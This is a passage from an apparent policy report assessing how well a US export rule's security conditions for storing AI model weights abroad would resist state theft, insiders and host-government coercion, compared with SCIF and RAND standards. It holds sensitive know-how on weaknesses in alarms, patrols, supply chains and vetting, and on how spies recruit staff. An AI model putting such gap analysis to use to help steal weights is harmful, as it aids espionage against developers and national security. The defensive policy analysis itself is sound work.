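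Section 3-4.6.10 requires emergency exits to have no hardware on the outside, a government-approved deadbolt, and an alarm that is always on and also sounds at the door. The exits must also meet the general requirements for doors in the outer wall. Oddly, BIS did not cite the subsection on the main entrance, which a spy with a convincing badge would use. That subsection requires a combination lock and an automated access control device.

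Section 3-4.17.3, the most substantial, requires an alarm system independent of those protecting other facilities, with sensors on outer doors and any other opening a person could fit through. Motion sensors must cover the places where valuable items are stored or the paths to them. The system also needs an encrypted line to the monitoring station and 24 hours of backup power. Except at emergency exits, however, the section requires this protection only when the room is unoccupied, so a data center with technicians on shift all night could have left its motion sensors off. The section also relies on a government official to approve the alarm plans, and a commercial data center would have had no such official.

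### What BIS left out

The table lists parts of the Pentagon and intelligence standards that paragraph 14 did not adopt. If a requirement differs for rooms inside and outside the United States, the table gives the one for rooms outside.

| Subject | Requirement | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floors and ceilings | In most cases, five minutes of resistance to forced entry, or a vault | Burglary |
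| Wall finish | Even finish and paint from the true floor to the true ceiling | Secret entry, since a patched hole is easier to see |
| Vents and ducts | Bars or grilles on most openings larger than 96 square inches | Intruders who avoid the doors |
| Personal devices | Lockable cabinets outside the main entrance | Phones and recorders that staff or visitors carry in |
| Builders | US companies and citizens in general, with security clearances for the finishing work | Devices hidden in the structure |
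| Emanations | Expert review, with shielding and filters where necessary | Eavesdropping on signals from equipment |
| Accreditation | Inspection and formal approval by a government official | Owners who overrate their own security |

BIS borrowed the intelligence agencies' method of analyzing risk. The threat, vulnerability, probability and consequence analyses in paragraph 14 follow the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* almost word for word. But in that specification, the accrediting official and the site's security manager use the analysis to decide which measures a room needs, while the rule left that decision to the company.

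SCIFs hold the kind of secrets whose protection RAND used as its benchmark for SL5. The SCIF standard was therefore the right one for defending against the strongest attackers, but BIS required only a small part of it.

There were good reasons not to require the whole standard. Its soundproofing rules are useless in a server hall, where nobody discusses secrets. Its rules on builders would have excluded almost every existing commercial data center abroad, and they are expensive. DoD warned in 2013 that intelligence policy could raise the cost of overseas SCIFs significantly, mainly by restricting who may design and build them.

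Fisher, who manages facilities security at the manufacturer Honeywell Aerospace, estimates in *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) that a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space. In January 2025, the same month BIS published the diffusion rule, the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the United States to meet the current standard by the end of 2028. Owners of rooms that already held intelligence secrets got almost four years to modernize them, while BIS gave commercial data centers one year to meet paragraph 14.

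Cost doesn't explain all the omissions, though. Phone cabinets, grilles on large ducts and a coat of paint are cheap, and a company could have added them to an existing building within the year.

### Is 15 minutes fast enough?

The basic test of physical protection is whether, after the first alarm, the barriers hold intruders back for longer than guards take to arrive. The *Secure Storage SMS Checklist* includes the same test for storage rooms, which is whether the walls withstand hand tools for at least as long as the response takes.

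Paragraph 14 set R at 15 minutes but did not set D. Suppose intruders need one minute to cross the grounds, five to get through a wall built to the intelligence standard for rooms abroad, and two to open a locked cage around the servers. If a sensor at the fence detects them, D is eight minutes, and they have seven minutes with the servers before the guards arrive. If the company relies on patrols and indoor motion sensors instead, the alarm may not sound until they are through the wall. D is then two minutes, and they have 13 minutes with the servers. In that case D would still be two minutes if the wall were plasterboard, because they would get through it before the alarm sounded.

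Some government standards allow more than 15 minutes for a response. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon checklist, allows 30 minutes for rooms with material classified as secret, provided there are other layers of security. The intelligence agencies' *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* is stricter. Outside the United States, it allows 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved safes or a vault, but requires a response within five minutes if they are in the open or if staff occupy the room around the clock. Servers running an AI model are closer to the second case. A five-minute response would also have passed the test in the fence-sensor example, because D was eight minutes.

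A break-in that sets off alarms is a poor way for a state to steal weights. If the company has encrypted its drives and kept the keys elsewhere, the stolen drives are useless. The company also knows about the break-in at once, so it can change its passwords and search for planted devices. A missile or drone attack can destroy a data center and disrupt its service, but it doesn't give the state the weights.

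An intelligence service would prefer to enter without setting off an alarm, so the response time wouldn't matter. RAND's experts expected OC5 operations to manage this at an average technology company, and patrols would not make it much harder. The Pentagon checklist accepts an inspection every four hours as a substitute for an alarm. If a patrol passes a door that often, and intruders arrive at a random time and need 20 minutes there, the patrol would meet them about 8 percent of the time (20 of every 240 minutes). Professionals would reduce that chance by watching the patrol first.

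This makes the tampering clause potentially the most valuable of the five conditions against a state. If a server erases its encryption keys when someone opens the case, a spy who reaches the rack may leave with nothing usable. A paper seal would not have satisfied the clause, because it can reveal tampering but can't defeat it. But BIS did not specify which equipment needed protection, what kinds of tampering it had to withstand or how to test it. A mechanism that stops a dishonest technician with a screwdriver might fail against a state laboratory that has bought the same server and practiced on it. RAND's SL5 goes much further with its tamperproof devices.

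### Signals that leak from the equipment

Working electronics give off faint radio signals, some of which travel out of a room along power lines, pipes and ducts. An eavesdropper with the right receiver can sometimes recover data from them. The US government calls the study and control of these signals TEMPEST. For each SCIF, a certified specialist reviews the risk and recommends measures such as foil inside the walls, filters on power lines and nonconductive breaks in metal ducts. Fisher describes the finished room as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but DoD requires shielding only where the review calls for it.

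On military bases inside the United States, separating the equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets from the rest is normally enough to protect against emanations. DoD warns that a room may need more protection if it is abroad, off a military base, close to a foreign entity, or next to a non-government tenant. A commercial data center in Abu Dhabi would meet at least the first two conditions. RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 include protection against emanations, but Paragraph 14 did not mention them.

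It is unclear how much this omission matters, because RAND's experts disagreed about side-channel attacks, the category that includes emanations. Emanations are probably a bad way to collect terabytes of weights, since the signals are weak and thousands of neighboring machines add noise. They are better suited to capturing small secrets, such as encryption keys. An intelligence service could use a captured key to unlock a drive or backup it had stolen another way, so a company relying on encryption to make stolen drives useless would have had reason to worry.

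### Equipment that arrives compromised

A state can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. Three other paragraphs of Supplement 10 covered the origin, shipment and disposal of hardware, but they applied only to validated end users and were not among the conditions for storing weights.

Paragraph 3 required a validated end user to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in countries of concern. It also excluded equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks. These requirements would have closed the easiest route, in which a government orders a manufacturer in its own country to put a weakness into its products or their updates.

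But whether chips and networking equipment were allowed depended on where their producer was headquartered, so an American company's network switch would have passed even if a factory in China had assembled it. The paragraph also left out many ordinary components, such as power supplies and minor chips on a server's circuit board. RAND's upper security levels call for vetted supply chains. A ban based on headquarters is a weak substitute because a state can tamper with a trusted company's product without the company knowing.

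Paragraph 16 addressed one way of doing that, intercepting shipments. The data-center company and its chip supplier had to agree on a security plan that included approved shippers, a documented chain of custody, protection against tampering, and an inspection on arrival. The company had 30 days to report any tampering to BIS, and the paragraph did not forbid installing the suspect chips in the meantime.

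The intelligence agencies are stricter even about building materials. For a SCIF abroad, materials that inspectors can't examine must travel under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, the builders must treat it as compromised and not use it. When buyers purchase such materials locally, they choose at random from stock on the shelf, without warning the supplier or mentioning a SCIF, so that a hostile service can't tamper with the items beforehand. A data center can't buy AI chips that way because it orders thousands of them months ahead from one of very few suppliers, and an intelligence service may well learn of the order. Inspection therefore matters more for chips, although a modification inside a chip is extremely hard to find.

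Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips. Its stated purpose was to keep the chips from prohibited uses, such as exceeding the rule's limits on computing power, so it mainly protected against diversion of the hardware. Old storage drives pose a greater risk to model weights, and the FedRAMP High baseline already requires companies to wipe those drives.

A facility that held controlled weights only under the license exception had none of these three duties. Its FedRAMP High controls included component inspections and an anti-tampering program, but they let the company decide when to inspect and did not exclude equipment by country of origin. Supplement 10 would not have stopped such a facility from connecting the servers that held the weights to switches from a Chinese manufacturer, even though a validated end user with no controlled weights would have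 had to remove the same switches.

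## Would the personnel and ownership checks have stopped insiders and the host government?

Paragraph 18 of Supplement 10 covered the people whom the guards are supposed to let in. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company that stored controlled weights abroad had five duties toward its staff:

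- It had to develop a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems.
- It had to check people with unescorted access to the data center against the US Treasury's sanctions lists.
- It was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of a country of concern, or for anyone on the sanctions lists or BIS's own Entity List.
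- It had to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company from a country of concern, in case continuing ties or obligations gave that person a reason to act for such a company.
- It had to run an insider-threat program that followed a guide from CISA.

The middle three duties applied only to people with unescorted access to the data center. An engineer who administers the servers from another country never enters the building, so only the general vetting plan clearly covered them, and the company decided what that plan contained. The checks also didn't cover escorted visitors. An escort is a weak safeguard if they can't follow the work they are supervising, as Microsoft's arrangement with engineers in China showed.

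The exclusion was also crude. It had no time limit or minimum rank, so it arguably covered a Russian programmer who did compulsory military service at 18 and emigrated 20 years ago. It would have missed a Chinese intelligence officer with a cover job at a company in Singapore, because the officer would have hidden their real employer. BIS also wrote that companies "should" exclude people with such a history, although most duties in the same list use "must".

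The FedRAMP High baseline in paragraph 14 filled part of the gap by requiring companies to screen staff before giving them access and again later. But NIST's control doesn't specify what the screening must examine.

### What a list check misses

A check at hiring can't detect a decision that an employee makes years later. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing secrets three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages, including information about the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. In 2023 he founded an AI company in China and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today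 (2026).

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding received one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing.

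No court has found that Ding worked for a state, and he took documents, which are far smaller than model weights. But if a disorganized thief could take thousands of pages from Google, an employee coached by an intelligence service could probably do better. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Those sanctions came about four years after the thefts began, too late for any list check to have helped Google.

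Some recruits don't know whom they are helping. RAND points out that recruiters can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the target. They might tell an employee who wants AI companies to be more open that the files will go to transparency campaigners, or tell one who fears rapid progress that the files will help to slow it down. Such an employee could honestly deny any tie to China. Recruiters can also start by asking for a small favor, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to report the employee for it.

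Other insiders act for money. In October 2026, a US court sentenced two men linked to Chinese intelligence to 30 months each in a case involving attempts to recruit US military personnel. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) mentions a cash drop of $10,000 and instructions for a later payment of about $20,000. An OC4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, could afford hundreds of payments that size.

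Threats can work on people who would refuse a bribe. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Paragraph 18 specifically required a closer look at an applicant's ties only if the applicant had worked for a company from a country of concern. An engineer with parents in Shanghai who had never worked for such a company could have passed vetting without that closer look, unless the employer's own plan required it.

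The insider-threat program had the best chance of catching a recruited employee, because it continued after hiring. A good program watches for staff who copy unusual files and gives their colleagues a safe way to report worries. But CISA wrote its guide as voluntary advice for many kinds of organization, and no independent assessor had to judge whether a facility had followed it well.

The number of people with access matters at least as much as the vetting. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting to work for a foreign state (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 200 people would do so within a year would be about 63 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 10 percent. Neither paragraph 14 nor paragraph 18 limited the number of people with access.

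### How a US security clearance differs

The US government investigates people before it lets them see classified information. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, criminal record and past jobs. For a top-secret clearance, investigators also check records and interview the applicant and acquaintances such as colleagues and neighbors. Officials then weigh the results, including whether a foreign government could pressure a relative. The government traditionally repeated the investigation after five years for top-secret clearances and ten for secret ones, but it has been replacing these cycles with continuous checks of criminal, financial and other records.

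Paragraph 18 contained almost none of this. It didn't require companies to ask about debts or relatives, interview anyone who knew the applicant, or repeat the checks on a fixed date.

A data-center company abroad couldn't simply have copied the clearance process. The government, not the employer, decides who gets a clearance, and it normally grants them only to US citizens. A private company has no right to see foreign police or intelligence files, and privacy and labor laws may restrict what it can ask. A technician in Abu Dhabi may have lived in three countries, each with its own records. The easiest document to get may be a police certificate from the host state, but that certificate is worthless if the host state planted the technician. Investigations abroad are possible, since US embassies vet their local staff, but embassies have their own security officers and contacts with the local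 police.

Clearances don't stop every spy either. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND also cites China-based hackers' theft of tens of millions of clearance questionnaires from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The details about debts and relatives that help an employer judge the risk also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. A data center that vetted its staff thoroughly would have had to protect its vetting files almost as carefully as the weights.

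### RAND's personnel measures

Most of the personnel measures in RAND's summary of its security levels apply after hiring. The table compares the main measures with the diffusion rule. It omits the caps on access and the approval rules, which belong to network security.

| RAND's measure | Level | Nearest requirement in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat program | SL3 | A program on CISA's model |
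| Staff who know that the company monitors their use of the weights | SL3 | Logs of use, but no duty to tell staff |
| Red-team exercises that test insider threats | SL3 | Red-team exercises under FedRAMP High, with no required insider scenario |
| Advanced insider-threat program | SL4 | None beyond CISA's model |
| Occasional tests of employees' integrity | SL4 | None |
| Vetting of investors and others with influence | SL4 | An ownership review, for validated end users only |
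| Supervised access for everyone | SL5 | Unescorted access for people who pass the checks |
| Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material | SL5 | None |

As written, paragraph 18 came close to the SL3 insider program but included little from the levels RAND designed to defend against states. Supervised access is probably the most valuable measure it left out. If technicians always work in pairs and a spy service has an independent 10 percent chance of recruiting each one, it has only a 1 percent chance of recruiting both members of a particular pair. Pairing helps less if the service can choose among many pairs or influence who works together.

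As an integrity test, the company could stage bribe offers and see how many employees report them. Such tests can damage trust between managers and staff. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

### The ownership test

A company's owners can influence it without recruiting any of its staff. Paragraph 13 therefore required validated end users and their parents and subsidiaries to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence related to a country of concern. The review started from the factors the US government applies to companies with classified contracts. BIS added the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its leaders and owners, any record of unauthorized technology transfer, relevant security agreements between governments, and anything else that let foreign interests influence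 its management.

Paragraph 3 supported this review by requiring validated end users to report stakes held by entities from countries of concern and debts owed to those entities. It exempted very small investments in companies listed on an allied stock exchange.

Neither paragraph bound a facility that held weights only under the license exception. Paragraph 18 begins by mentioning "the personnel security requirements in Section 13", but this reads more naturally as a reminder to validated end users of a duty they already had. A cautious lawyer might still have advised a facility under the exception to vet its leaders in the same way.

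Paragraph 13 also limited the review to influence related to countries of concern, whereas any foreign interest can matter in the review for classified contracts. RAND warns that an investor can gain leverage through money that looks innocent at first, then promote a partnership that gives an outside institution legitimate access. If the host state's investment fund owned a large part of an American cloud company, the company would still have been headquartered in the United States and could still have used the exception.

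### When the host state is the attacker

BIS aimed nearly all these checks at countries of concern, but the host state usually has the most power over a data center. It commands the police, and its courts may be able to order a company to hand over data and keep quiet about it. It regulates the telecoms companies that carry the facility's traffic, may own the utility that supplies its electricity, and decides which foreign employees get visas. Staff who are its citizens are subject to its laws, and their families often live there too.

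Under paragraph 18, a company was supposed to turn away a former clerk from a Chinese ministry but could have given unescorted access to a former officer of the host state's intelligence service.

A company that stores weights in a friendly country should still expect to receive lawful orders there. RAND's example of access that an organization's own leaders approve is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet traffic with court authorization.

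Paragraph 14 required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but no private company can prevent a seizure by the government that commands the local police. A host government that was safe when the weights arrived may also be out of power a year later. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint, according to RAND.

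If soldiers raided the data center openly, the company would at least know. If it kept its encryption keys abroad and staff could cut the power in time, the soldiers might get only encrypted drives. A secret order to one local technician is more dangerous. The state could tell the technician to connect a device to a server and make it a crime to tell the employer. The insider-threat program would then depend on the technician risking prison to report the order.

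### What protection remained?

The main protection was the company's nationality. The license exception required the recipient to come from the United States or a listed ally, so the US government could punish it for carelessness, and its managers at home could refuse to cooperate with the host government. Those managers could also keep keys and administrator rights outside the host country, but paragraph 18 didn't require them to. A refusal from headquarters also does little to protect a local employee whom the police have threatened.

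A universal validated end user faced somewhat more supervision. Under paragraph 5, it had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under its authorization and report plans for data centers in new countries. BIS could then set extra conditions for entry, which might have included limits on local staff or on where the company kept its keys. For companies from listed allies, paragraph 6 also capped at 7 percent the share of computing power they could place in any one country outside that group. The cap limited how many chips one host could seize, but it did not protect model weights, because a single facility can hold a complete copy.

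Government-to-government arrangements were the most direct way to restrain a host. The host could promise in writing not to compel staff or seize equipment, and to help investigate thefts. Paragraph 12 required such an arrangement before a company from outside the listed allies could become a national validated end user. If either government withdrew, the company could lose its status, and universal validated end users could lose the right to operate in that country.

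BIS applied this requirement to companies that generally couldn't hold controlled weights, not to the American and allied companies that could. Paragraph 12 also set no minimum terms, so an arrangement could have covered chip resale but not weights or staff.

### Would a host state want to protect the weights?

A host state with billions of dollars invested in data centers has good reason to protect the weights. It wants more chips, the next generation of models and foreign customers who trust its facilities. If it stole the weights, it might gain one model that newer ones will soon surpass, and it could lose access to all three. It can already use the model through the normal interface, so theft would mainly give it a version that has no safeguards and that Washington can't switch off.

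A host's security services could also be the best defense against China or Russia. They can check police and border records that no foreign company may see, watch suspected intelligence officers, and send armed police within minutes. A cooperative host could have closed several of the gaps in paragraph 18.

This argument is strong in ordinary times, but it depends on the host expecting to get caught. Suppose continued access to American technology is worth $20 billion to a host (another invented figure). If the host sees a 50 percent chance that Washington would discover a theft and cut it off, stealing pays only if the weights are worth more than $10 billion. At a 5 percent chance, that threshold falls to $1 billion. Good detection therefore deters a host as well as helping catch it.

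The incentive also weakens in a crisis, because a host that already expects to lose its chips and models has much less to lose by taking the weights. An intelligence chief may not care about the investment ministry's plans, and a government that would never steal the weights for itself might trade them to China for something it needs more. BIS could have weighed these risks when it considered a license application or a universal validated end user's new data center, but a facility that relied only on the exception could have received the weights without any official assessing the host.

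## Was the rule built to stop state theft or to stop diversion?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concentrated on which companies could receive model weights and chips, and on making sure they did not pass them on. If it had mainly feared theft by foreign governments, it would probably have assessed each host state before allowing weights in. BIS did worry about theft, but its conditions are much better suited to guarding against careless storage, resale and ordinary crime than against an intelligence operation.

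### What BIS said it feared

BIS wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, increased the risk of "theft or diversion". It saw some risk even when the recipient was a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls. It considered weights riskier than chips and called the potential risks from even one case of diversion "extreme".

Most of the examples in the preamble are about diversion. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. To show how much harm a single diversion of model weights could do, it imagined a terrorist organization with permanent access to a model's full abilities. The preamble mentions foreign intelligence services as users of advanced AI, but not as the ones who would steal it.

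BIS also added a warning sign for cloud companies to its compliance guidance. An American cloud company might, for example, train a model for the US subsidiary of an Emirati group. When training ends, the subsidiary receives the weights and can send them to its parent in Abu Dhabi without any hacking. BIS told cloud companies in this position to ask whether the customer intends to export the model, because they might otherwise be aiding a violation.

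BIS also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread. Yet the last line of Supplement 10 let companies publish weights intentionally. An American developer could have released its best model to everyone, including users in China, but would have needed a compliant facility to keep a private copy in Abu Dhabi. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

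### A threat analysis with no named attacker

Paragraph 14e came closest to making companies think about spies. It required a security plan that analyzed who might attack and what they could do, where the facility was vulnerable, how likely an attack was, and what harm it would do. But BIS did not name an attacker that the facility had to withstand. One company could have planned for ransomware gangs and another for Chinese intelligence, and both would have met the requirement.

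This flexibility has some justification, because a data center in Oslo faces different dangers from one in Abu Dhabi, and the people who run a site usually know its weak points better than a regulator in Washington. But the company judged its own analysis, with no official to review it as there would be for an intelligence facility.

The paragraph also let the company measure losses in dollars, which encourages a company to count only its own losses. Suppose a company puts the chance of a state theft at 2 percent a year and its own loss at $500 million (all figures here are invented). Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it has no commercial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to US security, that expected harm is $400 million a year. The paragraph allowed other measures of loss, such as the effect on a mission, but did not require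 companies to count harm to anyone else.

### Which conditions addressed which threat

| Threat | Main conditions | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient resells chips or passes on weights | Headquarters test for weights, limits on chip transfers, twice-yearly chip counts | Well for chips, less well for files that anyone with access can copy |
| Careless storage | FedRAMP High, dedicated machines, yearly attestation | Well |
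| Theft by criminals | Monitoring, security operations center, output limits, insider-threat program | Fairly well, with gaps below RAND's SL3 |
| A top-priority state operation | Exclusion of former officials from countries of concern, tamper protection, ownership review for validated end users | Obstacles, but no requirement matched to the attacker |

The measures against resale were the most concrete. Validated end users had to give BIS a count of their chips at each facility every February and August. Companies applying for national status had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Neither method can detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them without moving a chip.

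To protect model weights, BIS relied mainly on restricting who could receive them. This is a sensible defense against a customer who might sell a copy, but it does much less to prevent theft, because spies go after valuable models even when the companies holding them are honest.

### Supporters and critics

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that the rule used computing power to shape where AI spread. It was meant to preserve American and allied leadership, manage security risks and let other countries benefit. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) described a "full-stack" approach that went beyond hardware to close gaps involving cloud access and the cyber theft of model weights.

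BIS itself made the best case for the security conditions, arguing that validated status would reward companies for "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". The reward was large. Through 2027, a country outside the listed allies could receive licensed chips equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A single national validated end user could build up more than six times as much there without using any of the country's allowance. BIS had never controlled weights before, so even a modest standard for foreign facilities added requirements where there had been none.

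But most of that reward went to companies that wanted chips. A national validated end user generally could not hold controlled weights, so the incentive would have improved security at many data centers that held no such weights. It would have helped protect weights mainly where American and allied companies sought validated status.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 67 public comments by May 16, 2025, the day after the deadline, according to its notice in the Federal Register. Two groups that favored strong controls wanted more attention to the security of model weights. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the security of important models on foreign soil one of three objectives in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic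 risks from AI, supported the framework in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and stressed that weight security was becoming more important. MIRI filed its comment the day after the Commerce Department announced the repeal.

IAPS also cited past diversion as a reason to take resale seriously. Smugglers had already moved large quantities of restricted chips into China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly, despite sanctions, made enough chip dies for Huawei to build a million AI accelerators. BIS was responding to a known, continuing problem when it wrote rules about subsidiaries and chip counts.

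Security specialists were more pessimistic about theft. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that the industry could secure model weights but was not yet close to doing so. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that AI data centers had mostly been treated like any other data center, with no dedicated effort on their cybersecurity. That criticism fits paragraph 14, which started from a general cloud baseline, better than paragraph 15, which BIS wrote for AI. Neither work proves that the rule was too weak, but both make it hard to believe that meeting a general standard would protect a company against state attackers.

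Other critics thought the rule would cost too much. In its comment to BIS, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need to spread their models worldwide to collect usage data and earn back their investments. It put pledged investment in AI at $1 trillion over four years. This objection is weaker for closed models, because the rule left foreign customers free to use them through programming interfaces. It is stronger where a service needs a local copy of the model to work well, and BIS conceded that developers might need to store models abroad for that reason.

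### The easiest copy to steal

Thieves can target whichever copy of the weights is easiest to steal, so securing the foreign copies may achieve little if a poorly protected one remains in California.

Suppose thieves have a 30 percent chance of stealing the model's copy in California and a 40 percent chance of stealing the one abroad. A group that can make only one attempt targets the foreign copy and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the rule cuts the foreign figure to 10 percent, the group targets California instead and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The chance that the model is stolen falls by only 10 points, even though the foreign copy is 30 points safer, and more security spending abroad would not lower it further.

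The result is different if a state can try to steal both copies. If the attempts are independent, the state gets the weights 58 percent of the time before the improvement (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) and 37 percent afterwards (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Foreign security therefore helps more against persistent attackers than the simple argument implies. Even so, 37 percent is higher than the 30 percent chance of theft if the company kept no copy abroad.

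Which copy is easiest to steal also depends on the thief. A Gulf intelligence service can send police into a building at home but not into one in Virginia. A criminal who works entirely online may not care which country the server is in. A hacker who takes over a senior administrator's account may be able to use company-wide systems to reach every copy at once.

The least secure copy of a model's weights may not be in a data center at all. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably scale this back. If a researcher had flown to London with controlled weights on a laptop, that would have been an export, and the laptop could hardly have met paragraph 14. The rule would not have applied while the laptop stayed in San Francisco. The purpose-built SL5 data centers proposed in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference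 Data Centers* (2026) would likewise not prevent the theft of a less secure copy that a developer kept elsewhere.

### Who protected the weights in the United States?

In 2025, no federal law set a general security standard for a private developer's model weights inside the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed leading developers to report how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, five days after BIS published the diffusion rule.

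US states have since passed their own laws, which mainly require disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Each developer writes its own framework, so these laws do not set a minimum level of security for weights.

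The federal government intervened more forcefully in June 2026, but to restrict foreign access to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter that required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

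Commerce justified the letter partly by the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. This identified the kind of state recipient it feared, which BIS had not done in paragraph 14e. However, the letter was reportedly prompted by a way around the models' safeguards, and it restricted who could use the models rather than requiring protection of their files. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). A June 2 executive order had set up what Mayer Brown describes as voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models.

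After the June order, Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. The case for domestic rules is strong at least for weight security, because export law does not cover copies of the weights that never leave the country.

Developers' own standards did not fill the gap in 2025. That May, Anthropic announced tighter security for its newest model, but the new standard was meant mainly to stop non-state attackers and expressly excluded states that specifically targeted the company. This matches Thiergart's estimate that most leading companies were only then moving into SL3. A foreign facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 might well have been no easier for anyone but the host state to steal from than its owner's facilities at home. BIS could have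 demanded SL5 abroad, but thieves other than the host state would then have had even more reason to target the American copies.

### What is a stolen model worth?

BIS assumed that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than the best open one. On that assumption, stolen weights lose much of their value once open models catch up, which now happens quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

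Three months is a much shorter lead than BIS intended. BIS set the chip limits for national validated end users to keep their computing clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models.

Paragraph 15's six-month test looks better when new models have only a short lead over freely downloadable ones. Thieves who need six months to copy a newly released model would finish about three months after an equally good one became free to download. A defense can therefore succeed by delaying a theft, though this helps little if the thieves can compress the weights and finish in two weeks.

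The short lead also makes a year-long operation to steal a single model look pointless. A state would instead aim for lasting access, so it could take each new model as the developer finished it. It might even get a model before release, which would give it a longer lead than Raschka's comparison suggests, because Raschka compared open models only with closed ones already available to the public.

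IAPS called weight theft a potential "compute shortcut" because the thief skips the enormous cost of training. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and IAPS noted that Chinese companies had less computing power than American ones. A state short of chips might not be able to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but it could probably find enough chips to run it for a few hundred hackers or weapons scientists.

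A few months could matter most in hacking. On June 26, 2026, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown. An early release like this gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. If a foreign state stole the weights at the start, it could search for the same flaws while defenders were still looking for them, and without safeguards. It could also keep using any flaw that nobody had fixed, long after open models had matched the stolen one.

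A stolen closed model's lead over open models could last longer if progress slowed. In its comments to BIS, MIRI raised the possibility of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. If open developers joined such a pause, they would stop catching up for as long as it lasted.

Know-how may be worth more than any one set of weights to a state that wants to build its own frontier models. RAND pointed out in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. Paragraph 14 required data centers to treat proprietary training techniques and weights as equally sensitive. But classification 4E091 covered only the weights, so the license exception did not require a company to keep its techniques in a compliant building, and a spy could have looked for them in an ordinary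 office.

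## What would a standard aimed at the strongest states add?

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers research know-how as well as weights. It is meant to stop RAND's OC5 class, the top-priority operations of the most capable states, whereas Supplement 10 did not specify an attacker.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that FedRAMP High draws on. An overlay keeps the text of each control and adds guidance or fills in its blanks, so readers can compare the standard with Supplement 10 control by control.

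### Who wrote it, and for when

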